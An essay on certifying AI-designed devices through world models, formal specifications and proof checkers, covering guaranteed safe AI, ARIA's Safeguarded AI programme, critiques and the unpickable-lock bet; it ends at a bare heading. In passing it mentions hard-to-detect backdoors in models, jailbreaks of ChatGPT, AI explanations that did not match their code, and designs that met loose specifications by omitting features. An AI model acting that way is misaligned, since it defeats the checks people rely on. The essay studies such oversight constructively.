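# Certifying that devices designed by AI are safe against models of physics

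## What certifying an AI-designed device means

Certifying a device means formally accepting, based on evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use. The designer cannot do this without a certifying body, which may be a regulator, a classification society (an organisation that approves ships and offshore structures), or another authority entitled to refuse certification. "Device" here means anything designed and put to use, whether a program, a mechanical part or a machine that combines the two.

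AI systems now design many kinds of devices, and many of these devices have to stay within physical limits. For example, a beam can carry only a limited load, and a moving mass needs room to stop. The certifying body may have no particular reason to trust the AI system that produced a design. One approach that doesn't depend on that trust is to write down what the device must and must not do, check the design against a mathematical model of the physical world, and test that model against measurements.

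Some of these devices already exist. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Automatic Design of Efficient Underwater Gliders*, used an optimiser to search for hull shapes for underwater gliders, which are robots that move forward without propellers by sinking and rising. They 3D-printed two of the designs, one with two wings and one with four, and ran them in a swimming pool. In 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had proposed circuit changes for Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI models. OpenAI estimates that the changes shrank the logic cells by about 13% in one of the chip's calculating units and 10% in another. The manufactured chip worked with these changes.

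A jet engine proved harder. In the spring of 2026, MIT gave undergraduates four weeks to design, build and test a small one, with AI as their main engineering partner. According to MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?*, two teams reached a full engine test. The team that had resisted using AI won with an engine that produced net thrust, while the rotor in the other team's engine, designed with heavy use of AI, rubbed against the housing and seized. The winners also knew more about turbomachinery at the start, so the contest is weak evidence about AI. In all three projects, people set the requirements and made the object.

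### Three questions that people mix up

Someone who hears that an AI designed a crane will probably ask whether the AI is trustworthy. That question is about how the AI behaves in general, including how often it makes mistakes and whether it would hide a flaw. Tests of its behaviour, studies of its internals and its record on earlier jobs all help answer it.

Whether the design process was sound is a separate question. It concerns who set the requirements, which software and material data the process used, and whether anyone reviewed the late changes. An auditor can determine much of this from records.

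Engineers can determine whether this crane is safe by testing it and doing calculations based on its shape, mass and control program.

Whether a device is safe is a separate question from whether the AI that designed it can be trusted. A careful and honest AI can get a bracket wrong, and a bracket designed by an untrustworthy AI can still be sound. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the same separation for AI systems in general. The guarantee it proposes does not depend on how developers produced the system, and it can hold even if nobody can interpret the system's workings. The AI and its design process still matter, because checks on a device are seldom complete, and a reviewer has to rely on what is known about both for anything the checks don't cover.

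### The hoist, and what a certificate asserts

A hypothetical hoist illustrates the terms. Its aluminium arm is 1 m long and lifts 200 kg at the tip. A control program drives the hook and must stop it before it reaches the end stop, the solid block that marks the limit of travel. An AI system designed the arm's shape and wrote the program's code. The AI system is the proposer, meaning that it supplies candidate designs but has no authority to approve them.

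The device, D, is the design in full, meaning the arm's dimensions and alloy together with the program and the machinery it drives.

The world model, W, is a mathematical description of how the device and its surroundings behave. For the hoist, it consists mostly of physics equations for how aluminium bends under load and how a moving hook slows down. It also has to include uncertainties, since the strength of the alloy varies between batches and the brake's response time varies between uses. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover every future effect relevant to safety and err on the side of caution where it simplifies.

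The specification, S, is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. "The hook stops short of the end stop on every lift of up to 200 kg" is much closer to a specification than "The hoist must be safe", which nobody can check.

The verifier is the procedure or program that checks whether D meets S, given W. Its checkable result is the certificate. In symbols, let B(W, D) be the set of all behaviours that are possible for the device if the world works as W describes. Treat S as the set of acceptable behaviours. The certificate then asserts

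B(W, D) ⊆ S

or in words: given world model W, device D meets specification S. Every behaviour that the model leaves open is an acceptable one. Often nobody can prove so much, and the claim takes a weaker form, that under W the probability of a behaviour outside S is at most some small number p. Dalrymple and colleagues count both forms as quantitative guarantees, and also admit estimates of the bound that converge as the computer does more work.

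The relation has no term for the proposer, so the verifier has the same work to do whether a human, a language model or a random number generator designed the arm. The relation is also conditional on the W and S that someone chose, and a certificate that doesn't specify both has no definite meaning.

### Verification and validation

Engineers use the words "verification" and "validation" for two kinds of checking, but they disagree about what each word means. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a course from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), defines them the way people who run simulations do. Verification assesses how close the computed answer is to the exact solution of the mathematical model, and validation assesses how close the simulation is to experimental measurements. *Verification and Validation*, from NAFEMS, an association of simulation engineers, summarizes these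 as the questions "did we solve the equations right?" and "did we solve the right equations?"

An analyst computes the stresses in the hoist's arm by finite element analysis, which divides the arm into many small pieces and solves the equations on them. If the analyst halves the size of the pieces and the stress hardly changes, that is evidence for verification, but not evidence that real aluminium obeys the equations. Testing that requires hanging a weight on a real arm and measuring how far it bends.

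Systems engineers use "verification" and "validation" differently. A chart from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, pairs verification of the finished product with the question "Did we build it right?" and validation with "Did we build the right thing?" ASME warns that its own concepts are distinct from these. For certifying devices, it is convenient to combine the two usages. Verification covers both the check that D meets S and the check that a simulation solves its equations correctly. Validation is the experimental check that W describes reality well enough for its intended use.

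A model can be accurate enough but never exact, because every simulation is approximate. ASME attributes this to simplifying assumptions in the model, input data that are inexact or impossible to measure, and errors in the numerical solution. Validation is also limited, because experimenters compare a model with measurements only at particular points. Those points define what ASME calls the validation domain. The accuracy of a prediction is less certain outside this domain, where the model extrapolates from known results instead of interpolating between them.

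### How a certificate can be correct while the device fails

A bug in the verifier can make the certificate false. A device can also fail even though the verifier worked correctly, and this case is more instructive.

Chen and colleagues measured a gap of this kind in their gliders. They judged each design by its ratio of lift to drag, which for a glider equals the distance it moves forward for each metre it sinks. They 3D-printed a scale model of the hull that the optimiser had found for an angle of 9 degrees to the flow, and tested it in a wind tunnel. Near that angle the simulation was accurate, predicting a ratio of 7.53 where the tunnel gave 7.28. The agreement was poorer at 0 degrees, where the simulation gave 1.97 and the tunnel 1.10. The paper reports an overall error of 4.5%, which understates the disagreement because an underestimate at one angle cancels part of the overestimates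 at the others.

Then the team put the full glider in the pool. It moved forward at 9.6 cm per second and sank at 3.8, a ratio of 2.5. The energy a glider uses per metre of travel is inversely proportional to this ratio, so the real machine needed nearly three times as much energy per metre as the simulated one. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to friction from small surface details on the printed shells. Their simulation modelled the overall shape but left out such details and changes made in manufacture, such as the holes that let water in and air bubbles out.

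Suppose a specification had demanded a ratio of at least 5. A verifier working from the simulation would have certified the two-wing design, correctly, and the glider in the pool would have failed. Two things had gone wrong at once. W lacked a source of drag, and the object in the water was no longer quite the D that the computer had checked. (The glider did still beat the 0.3 that Chen and colleagues quote from the literature for a plain torpedo shape, so the method was of use. A certificate, though, concerns a stated limit, and doing better than an older design does not meet it.)

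The specification S can also be flawed. OpenAI had its models design small processors from written requirements and scored each design on speed if it passed the correctness checks. The models scored higher on this task than when they improved an existing processor. OpenAI notes that part of the advantage could come from the written requirements, which left room to omit features of the original processor, such as performance counters and some instructions. A design without those features would satisfy the specification but might disappoint a user who had assumed they would be included.

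Some of this doubt can be quantified. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model W is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a device that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each lift of the hoist is one step and the model is wrong on at most one lift in 10,000, the guarantee over 1,000 lifts is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The guarantee falls short of 100% because W may be wrong, even though the proof has no gap. The hard part in practice is justifying a value for ε.

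### How engineers earned confidence before AI

None of this is unique to AI. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) describes the older practice as relying on theories. An engineer has a theory of how the device turns inputs into outputs, simple enough to reason from, and tests the device largely to test that theory. Ten successful trials alone are weak evidence about thousands of future uses, but they are much stronger evidence if they confirm a simple theory, because the theory also covers the untested cases. Worden's example is the steam locomotive, a complicated machine whose safety case doesn't need to cover streets, fields and beaches because it runs on rails and very rarely leaves them.

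Engineers use the theory to calculate how a particular design should behave, and add a margin to allow for what the calculation leaves out. The usual measure of margin is the safety factor, the load a part can bear divided by the load it is expected to bear. A chain that breaks at 1,000 kg and is expected to carry at most 200 kg has a safety factor of 5. Engineers then run tests, often on single components first and on the whole machine later.

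Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show how much theory can improve safety. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Materials and inspection presumably improved over the same period, so theory may not explain the whole decline.

The remaining part is independent review, which organisations have tended to strengthen after accidents. ASME lists the loss of the space shuttle Columbia among the failures it attributes to erroneous modelling. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) originated in a 2004 report and the findings of the board that investigated that accident. Under the standard, a project defines the criteria for accepting a model, and a separate technical authority within NASA approves them.

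### What changes when AI does the designing

AI increases the number of candidate designs. OpenAI's processor test alone had 9,881 scored runs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, newer AI agents can operate chip-design software, changing a design and rerunning the analysis until the design meets its targets. A check that wrongly passes one bad design in a thousand works well for an office that submits five designs a year, but it would pass about ten out of 10,000 bad candidates.

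The designs also look less familiar, and engineers' judgement relies heavily on having seen something similar before. Chen and colleagues wanted to get away from the torpedo shapes of existing gliders, but they searched only blends of 20 hand-picked shapes, including marine animals and vehicles, so that the neural network that predicted lift and drag stayed close to what it had learned. Other projects go further from familiar designs. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* describes Frostbite, a processor from the company Architect Labs that exists so far only in simulation. The AI agents' first design document ran to 141 pages, and many of its figures were far from physically possible. The company discarded it, and the agents then wrote the specification in a language that translates into a form a proof checker can read.

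Finally, there may be no designer who can explain a choice. A reviewer who wonders why the hoist's arm has a hole near the wall could once have asked the person who put it there. An AI system will also give a fluent answer, but the reviewer has to check that answer too. Worden asked several online AI services for a program to compute the area of a circle from points where it crosses the axes, with an explanation of why the program was right. Most of the programs were correct, but some were not, and in some cases the explanation did not match the program. Newer models would probably do better on so small a problem, but that does not help the reviewer much with a large one. The reviewer needs a theory of the device that explains why an arm with that hole in it will hold 200 kg. The AI may well write that theory, as long as somebody else can check it.

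## Proposals to certify the device and not the AI that designed it

Since 2023 several researchers have proposed a general rule that an AI system may produce both the design and the argument for it, as long as something simpler and better understood checks them. Most of these researchers were working on the broader problem of how people could safely use an AI system that is more capable than they are and that they have no good reason to trust.

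### From proof-carrying code to Engineer AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the fact that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. They therefore propose that people state formally what a system must never do. AI can then write the system and a mathematical proof that it complies, but it must not write the program that checks the proof.

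This division of labour works because finding a proof is far harder than checking one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the search may need a very capable AI. A checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof and is written in 300 lines of Python, which an engineer could read in an afternoon.

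In a 1998 thesis, George Necula proposed "proof-carrying code", software that carries its own proof. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to machinery. A drone or a DNA synthesiser would contain secure hardware that blocks each action until it has checked a proof that the action obeys the rules. Breaking those rules would then be as impossible for the machine as perpetual motion. The physics this requires isn't ready, and they list it among the open problems. Someone has to describe a lock or a motor as a computation, bound the error in the description, and work out what that bound implies for the machine's behaviour.

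They also argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every possible world consistent with some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable adversary may find. This is right for a computer with finitely many states and exactly known rules, although the shortest proof may be too long to find. It is less clear for a physical device. If there is no proof that the hoist's arm holds, the axioms may be too weak, for instance by allowing for alloy far worse than any foundry delivers.

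In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, widened the idea into a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, built from the world model, specification and verifier described above. Their main target is an AI agent in operation, but the same components can be applied to a single design. They do not want to rely only on tests of the AI. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests could also miss a backdoor planted in a model, because a backdoor can be made cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. They also want the specification to encode the level of risk that society accepts, ideally decided through collective deliberation.

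In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, another of the co-authors, proposed Scientist AI with a different group in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. As Worden describes it, this system does not act on the world. It forms theories from evidence and keeps several of them at once, each with a probability. An inference machine then responds to questions with several possible answers and their probabilities. If asked whether the hoist's arm will last ten years, it would weigh rival theories of how the alloy weakens under repeated loads. Such a system could veto another AI's proposals, and could also help build the world model that a certificate depends on.

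Worden worries that Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks for both parts, so nobody would have a theory of the checker. He thinks the problem is manageable because checking a chain of probabilistic reasoning is easier than producing it. Ordinary software can do the check by averaging over many random samples, and the error shrinks in a well-understood way as the number of samples grows.

Worden's own proposal, from January 2026, is Engineer AI, which can only create devices. With each device it must deliver a tractable theory, one simple enough for people to reason from. The theory and a set of tests support a proof that the device is safe. Software that contains no AI checks the proof and rejects attempts until the AI supplies a correct one. Engineer AI also needs a world model and enough shared understanding with its user to establish what the user wants.

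Nobody has built such a system. Worden illustrates the idea with the circle problem he gave to online AI services, and its solution is a small example of a theory of a device. The circle crosses the x axis at a and b, so its centre lies midway between them, at X = (a + b)/2. It also crosses the y axis at c. The centre is equally far from all three points, so its height is Y = (c² + ab)/2c and the circle's area is π(Y² + (a − b)²/4). Anyone who follows these steps knows, without running the program, that it is right for every such circle. They can also see that the formula fails when c is 0, because it then divides by zero. This happens because the circle passes through the origin, which leaves only two distinct crossing points, too few to determine the circle.

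### Checking at build time or at run time

Worden calls Engineer AI a "build time guardrail". The alternative is a run-time guard, which in effect requires someone to make the safety case again every time the system runs.

In a run-time check, an AI system drives the hoist directly, and a guard inspects each command before the motor receives it. In a build-time check, the AI writes a control program once, a verifier checks the program, and the AI has no further role.

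A run-time guard has an easier task than a build-time verifier. Its sensors measure how fast the hook is moving and how far away the end stop is, and it has to check only the next command. The verifier has to cover every load, speed and brake response that the world model allows, but it can take a week over the proof, while the guard may have a few milliseconds. Engineers can also inspect, copy and test a finished program, which will not change, whereas an AI system that is still issuing commands might behave differently under conditions that nobody tried.

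Build-time and run-time checks can work together, since a run-time guard is itself a device that someone should check when it is built. Some parts, though, can only be checked at build time. An overload switch can stop workers from hanging 300 kg on the arm, but no guard can save a badly designed arm once a permitted load has started to tear it from the wall.

### The multiplier that is only a table

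Worden uses a thought experiment to argue for insisting on a theory. A program multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table, and nobody knows where the table came from. A tester tries 120 pairs, and every answer is correct. Worden thinks this gives no grounds for trusting the program with a 121st pair. The only theory of the program is the table itself, which is far too complex to reason from, and any entry could be wrong independently of the others. A pocket calculator might pass the same 120 tests and deserve trust, because there is a short explanation of why its method works for any pair of numbers, and the tests support that explanation.

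He considers the Bayesian reply that each success should make a correct table more probable. He answers that the starting probability is unknown and might be extremely small, so no finite number of tests is guaranteed to bring it near 1. The tests give strong evidence against a table with many errors but almost none against a table with very few. If the alternative to a correct table is one with half its entries wrong, each passed test on a random pair doubles the odds in favour of the correct table, and 120 of them multiply the odds by about 10³⁶. If the alternative has one wrong entry in 10,000, the same 120 tests multiply the odds by only 1.012.

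Worden slightly overstates his case when he writes that the tests show only that the program works for those test cases. If the tester picks pairs at random from those that users will enter, 120 successes in a row support a failure rate below about 2.5% with 95% confidence, without any theory of the table. That rate might be low enough for a toy, but to support a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the tester would need about three million successes in a row.

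The same arithmetic applies to an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, who suggest that a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles. A car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of no failures in a million miles, so 95% confidence again takes about three million safe miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the inference holds only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers might, for example, become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

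Another way to certify the table, without a theory, is to check every entry. A computer can check the million pairs of numbers up to 1,000 almost instantly. But 32-bit numbers form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, which would take nearly 600 years to check at a billion a second, so certifying a table of that size relies on a theory instead.

Physical devices always need some theory in this sense, because loads and temperatures vary continuously and nobody can test every value. The theory can be quite modest. For example, if the stress in the hoist's arm rises steadily with the load, a successful test at 200 kg also covers 150 kg. No such rule connects the entries in the table, so the entry for 150 could be wrong even if the entries next to it are right.

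### How much theory a safe device needs

Suppose the table's output sets the speed of a motor, and the only danger is a speed above 100. An engineer can add one line of code that replaces any larger number with 100. The motor is then safe whatever the table contains, and the engineer needs a theory only of that line and its connection to the motor. The machine may still be useless, because the products in the table may be wrong.

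Worden believes that no tractable theory of a large neural network is possible. He proposes enclosing the network in a controlling system that can veto it, so that engineers can reason about the whole system without understanding the network. His own proposal therefore implies that a device can be safe without a theory of how all of it works.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes a more refined guard, called black-box simplex, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. An advanced controller runs the machine while a simple, conservative one stands by. The guard checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine back to safety from where it will be in about two steps. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately. The guard does this without trying to prove that the advanced controller will always behave safely. In the hoist,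 an AI-written program could move the hook in any way, as long as a simple braking routine took over while there was still room to stop. The proof would cover the braking routine, the sensors and the switch between the controllers.

This works because a hook has a safe state, standing still. The arm has no such state, so to show that it holds 200 kg, someone has to show that the stress stays below the strength of the metal everywhere in the arm, which depends on the entire shape, the alloy and the way the load hangs. The theory has to explain only what the required property depends on, which is much more for the arm than for the guarded control program. Even for the arm, it can leave out why the AI preferred this shape and how the arm sounds when someone strikes it.

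### How ARIA's programme changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on such checks since 2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme had a budget of £59 million, according to the government's procurement service, Find a Tender. ARIA wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme aimed to provide quantitative guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

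David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out the plan in a thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). One strand of work would create a language for world models and specifications, and software to check proofs. Another would train AI systems to use these tools, and a third would apply them to real problems. If it worked, the results were supposed to persuade the world that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. In an early revision, ARIA (2024) decided to recruit the applications teams second instead of last, so that their needs could influence the tools.

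ARIA cancelled the strand devoted to training AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. ARIA was about to choose a team for the second phase of the strand, and he told colleagues that it would more likely than not choose nobody, since general-purpose models would soon have most of the required skills. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA did, and instead widened the toolkit, which had been meant for controlling physical systems, to include verifying software and computer hardware. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and other infrastructure whose connections had moved from dedicated wires to the internet.

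By May 2026 Ammann was the programme's director, and she published a second thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. She puts the money moved out of AI training at £18 million. She gives the pace of AI progress as one reason for the new course. The other is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient. Cybersecurity comes first, and medical devices, robots and industrial control are to follow as the tools mature. The programme ends in late 2027.

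The change means a longer wait for anyone who wants to certify a hoist. The new thesis's long list of possible applications includes flight dynamics and water treatment but no load-bearing structures. ARIA judged that results in software would come sooner and that the need there was more urgent. Nothing in the change shows that proofs about physical systems had failed.

Part of the toolkit bears on Worden's argument that there is no way to prove a general property of a neural network across a range of inputs. Ammann is counting on ways to do so for some networks that control machines. One is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a system, much like an energy. If the number falls at every step until the system reaches its resting state, the system must settle there. AI can search for a suitable function, and a small, trusted checker confirms that it has the required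 property. This would prove that the machine settles, without explaining how the network works. The programme is meant to test, among other things, whether the method extends to large systems.

Ammann also expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. They will have to examine those with particular care.

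### What a proof about the physical world can cover

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have concentrated on the same assumptions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular Python testing library Hypothesis, likes formal verification but declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the real world well enough.

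That seems right, but it matters where the problem has moved. For the hoist's arm, it moves to the behaviour of aluminium, which engineers can measure, and they can reuse the measurements for many more arms. Hatfield-Dodds considers a much harder case, Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesisers require a proof that a sequence is safe for humans. He estimates that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

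Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes the longest case against such proofs. His best example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover short circuits or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

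Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the harms people fear most from AI, or measure the initial conditions that such models need. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He expects AI to help find proofs but to help much less with modelling and specification, at least before AI surpasses human experts. ARIA's experience fits his forecast about proofs, since progress in general-purpose models made a special training effort unnecessary, but it does not settle his forecast about modelling and specification.

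Dickson takes supporters of these proposals to be promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may itself contain probabilities, so the approach does not depend on a rate of zero. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does allow probabilities in the specification, but Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of machines for which a violation is physically impossible, so Dickson's reading has some basis.

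Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model has to be accurate but not exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is accurate if the temperature turns out to be 31. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps more. Let R be the set of things the real device can do. If the model is sound, R ⊆ B(W, D), and if the verifier has correctly certified the device, B(W, D) ⊆ S. Then R ⊆ S, so the real device is safe even though the model is imprecise. The model also doesn't need complete data on initial conditions, since it can allow for a range of them.

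A model that allows for more than can really happen may rule out good devices along with bad ones. Ammann suggests, for example, that showing that none of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell would be enough to establish that it cannot infect people, with no need to simulate a body. She concedes that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

A generous model can even become useless. In the discussion below Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 list of projects, Omohundro gives the example of x − x, which is always 0, where x lies between 0 and 1. A simple method that tracks only the range of each quantity treats the two x's as unrelated, so it gives a range of −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x into ten pieces narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1, but takes ten times the work. Another participant objected that such bounds become extremely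 wide for large neural networks, and Omohundro agreed that trying to bound these might not be fruitful. He would instead have the network produce a simpler program or control policy, with a proof, to act in its place. This is essentially Engineer AI, described more than a year before Worden's paper.

The two sides nearly agree about a hoist. Ammann recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic behaviour does not dominate, but thinks it unpromising for chatbots. Dickson compares it to the models that structural engineers use, which he accepts as a source of estimates. Structural engineers have always relied on estimates with a safety margin, and people trust the bridges they design this way.

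Two of the objections apply to simple devices as well. Dickson asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, which can show that nobody has altered the proof or swapped the program, but not that a foundry used the right alloy or that the arm is as thick as the drawing specifies. Someone has to measure the arm or test a sample from the same batch, so the certificate depends on the inspection as well as the proof. Ammann's 2026 thesis lists the general problem as open.

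The other objection is that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people and organisations around a machine. Hatfield-Dodds makes this point in the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's list, and recommends the opening chapters of Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, a book that Tegmark and Omohundro also praise. A worker may tape down the hoist's limit switch to save time, or stand under the load. The proof that the hook stops would still be valid but would not protect the worker. A specification can cover some misuse, for instance by requiring that the hoist not run with a disabled switch, but only misuse that somebody thought of.

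Hatfield-Dodds argues that a few lines of code can turn an AI system that only makes tools into an agent. The code queries the system for the best next action, passes the answer to a robot, and repeats. Engineer AI would have the same problem, since "device" covers any program, including one that acts on its own. Limiting the AI to design work is therefore a weak protection unless the specification also limits what the AI may design.

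### The bet on an unpickable lock

Item 8 on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list is a "provably unpickable mechanical lock". Designers would simulate locks and ways of picking them, then either prove that a human design resists mechanical picking or have AI generate a new design that provably does. A lock makes a good test because it is small and cheap, and because skilled people will try hard to defeat it. Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach, and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail.

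A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apparently Goldhaber, accepted, putting up $1,000 against $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the verification does not show that nobody can pick it mechanically, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three consistent copies.
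- If the lock passes that stage, his opponent wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed, for example in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds.
- If it is unclear whether anyone produced the lock, or if nobody makes a credible attempt on a verified one, each side gives half its stake to a charity they both accept.
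- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys that are all secure against picking, and the pickers must be able to study it in advance.
- A member of the team behind LessWrong, the web forum, settles disputes, by deferring to the team's majority.

At these stakes, the bet is worth taking for anyone who gives the lock more than a one-in-eleven chance (about 9%). The taker later wrote that his own estimate had dropped below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical hardware to start within six months, but none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much progress better AI might make on its own.

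As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a formally verified mechanical lock, let alone made three. Unless one turns up before the end of the month, Hatfield-Dodds will win on the first condition. That would be weak evidence about whether such a proof is possible, since apparently nobody has tried. The lack of any announcement so far does count against the hope that easy demonstrations would follow quickly once the idea was public.

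The terms do not define "picking". Participants asked whether an electronic key with adjustable teeth and pressure sensors would count, and one suggested that finding a good definition was a large part of the task. At ten seconds per key, a thief could try all thousand keys in under three hours, so the proof would need either many more possible keys or a rule that trying keys isn't picking. Omohundro holds that every security claim is relative to a stated class of attackers. He would design the lock so that the part that reads the key is physically separate from the part that checks it, because lock pickers learn the right key from the way the two interact.

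People still build locks that they call unpickable without proving it. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) describes one from May 2026, in which the mechanism carries the key away from the keyhole before the pins test it. The maker sent copies to lock pickers, and one known as Lock Noob opened his with blank brass keys and a file. When he gently tried to turn the lock, the pins marked the brass wherever there was still too much metal. He filed those places down and tried again until the lock turned, which took more than an hour. The maker had added a plastic pin to prevent this attack, but it gave little trouble, and part of its top tore off. A proof that treated keys as perfectly rigid would not have covered the attack, because it depends on the pins denting soft brass.

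## The safety requirement and its formal version

The terms of the lock bet never defined "picking", and "safe" is no easier to define. The people who buy the hoist want nobody to get hurt. A verifier can't check that directly, because injuries don't appear in the equations for an aluminium arm or in the code of a control program. Somebody has to translate the wish into conditions on quantities that appear there, and each step can lose part of what the buyers wanted.

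### From "nobody gets hurt" to a checkable condition

Engineers begin with hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a device could cause harm. One influential method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises it as working from losses to hazards, then to unsafe control actions, and then to the constraints that prevent them. For the hoist, the main loss is an injury. The hazards are states that could lead to an injury, such as a falling load or a hook that slams into the end stop.

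The analyst then takes each command the control program can give and asks how it could cause a hazard. The command to apply the brake can cause one in four ways. If the program never gives it, the hook hits the end stop. If the program gives it at full speed for no reason, the load swings. The command can also come too late, or it can end too soon, so that the load drops before the motor has taken the weight. The analyst then writes constraints on the program that rule out each of these failures.

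Next, the analyst names the unacceptable states and expresses each as a limit on something measurable. To keep the hook from hitting the end stop, the gap between them must stay at least 20 mm on every lift of up to 200 kg, and someone has to choose and justify that figure. To keep the arm from breaking, the stress at every point must stay below the strength of the alloy.

No brake works every time, so the condition must also specify a tolerable probability of failure. ISO 13849, an international standard for machine controls, grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. Its second-highest grade, performance level d, requires an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If the hoist's stopping function barely meets this requirement, 10,000 such hoists, each running 500 hours a year, will have about five dangerous failures a year. A buyer might accept that,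 but should be shown the yearly figure as well as the hourly rate.

### Limit states and numerical targets

Structural engineers sort the unacceptable states of a load-bearing part into limit states, the conditions beyond which the part no longer does its job. The table below uses invented conditions for the hoist but real targets. The first three targets come from the 2002 edition of EN 1990, the basic European standard for structural design, and apply to ordinary buildings over a 50-year period. The last comes from Norwegian offshore standards. A workshop hoist would fall under other rules, but the figures give a sense of scale.

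| Limit state | Condition for the hoist's arm | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Does not break under a permitted load | β = 3.8, or about 1 failure in 14,000 |
| Fatigue | Has no dangerous crack after 100,000 lifts | β between 1.5 and 3.8, depending partly on how easily people can inspect and repair the part |
| Serviceability | Does not stay bent after a lift | β = 1.5, or about 1 in 15 |
| Accident | Stays up, perhaps damaged, after something hits it | Survives events with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year |

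The reliability index β is the average of the margin divided by its standard deviation, where the margin is the strength minus the load. If the margin follows a normal distribution, the probability that the load exceeds the strength is Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose the hardest pull on the hoist's arm in 50 years, including jerks, averages 260 kg with a standard deviation of 30 kg, and the strength of such arms has a standard deviation of 50 kg. The margin then has a standard deviation of √(30² + 50²), or about 58.3 kg. For β to reach 3.8, the average margin has to be 3.8 × 58.3, or about 222 kg. The average arm must therefore hold 260 + 222, or about 482 kg, which is 2.4 times the permitted load.

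Under aviation regulations for large aeroplanes, a failure that would kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must have an average probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and no single fault may cause it. Regulators based this figure on a rough calculation. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has around 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them.

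Nobody can confirm such a figure by testing, since 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components. If two independent channels each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ in an hour, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If a shared cause, such as water in a common connector, can disable both channels, the true probability is much higher.

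None of these numbers covers mistakes in the design or the requirements. EN 1990 says that the reliability index β may not match the actual frequency of collapse, which depends heavily on human error. Aviation rules don't assign a probability to software mistakes, but require a more rigorous development process where a mistake would have worse consequences. A hazard that the analyst missed therefore adds nothing to the calculated risk, however likely it is.

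### Why a specification needs assumptions about the world

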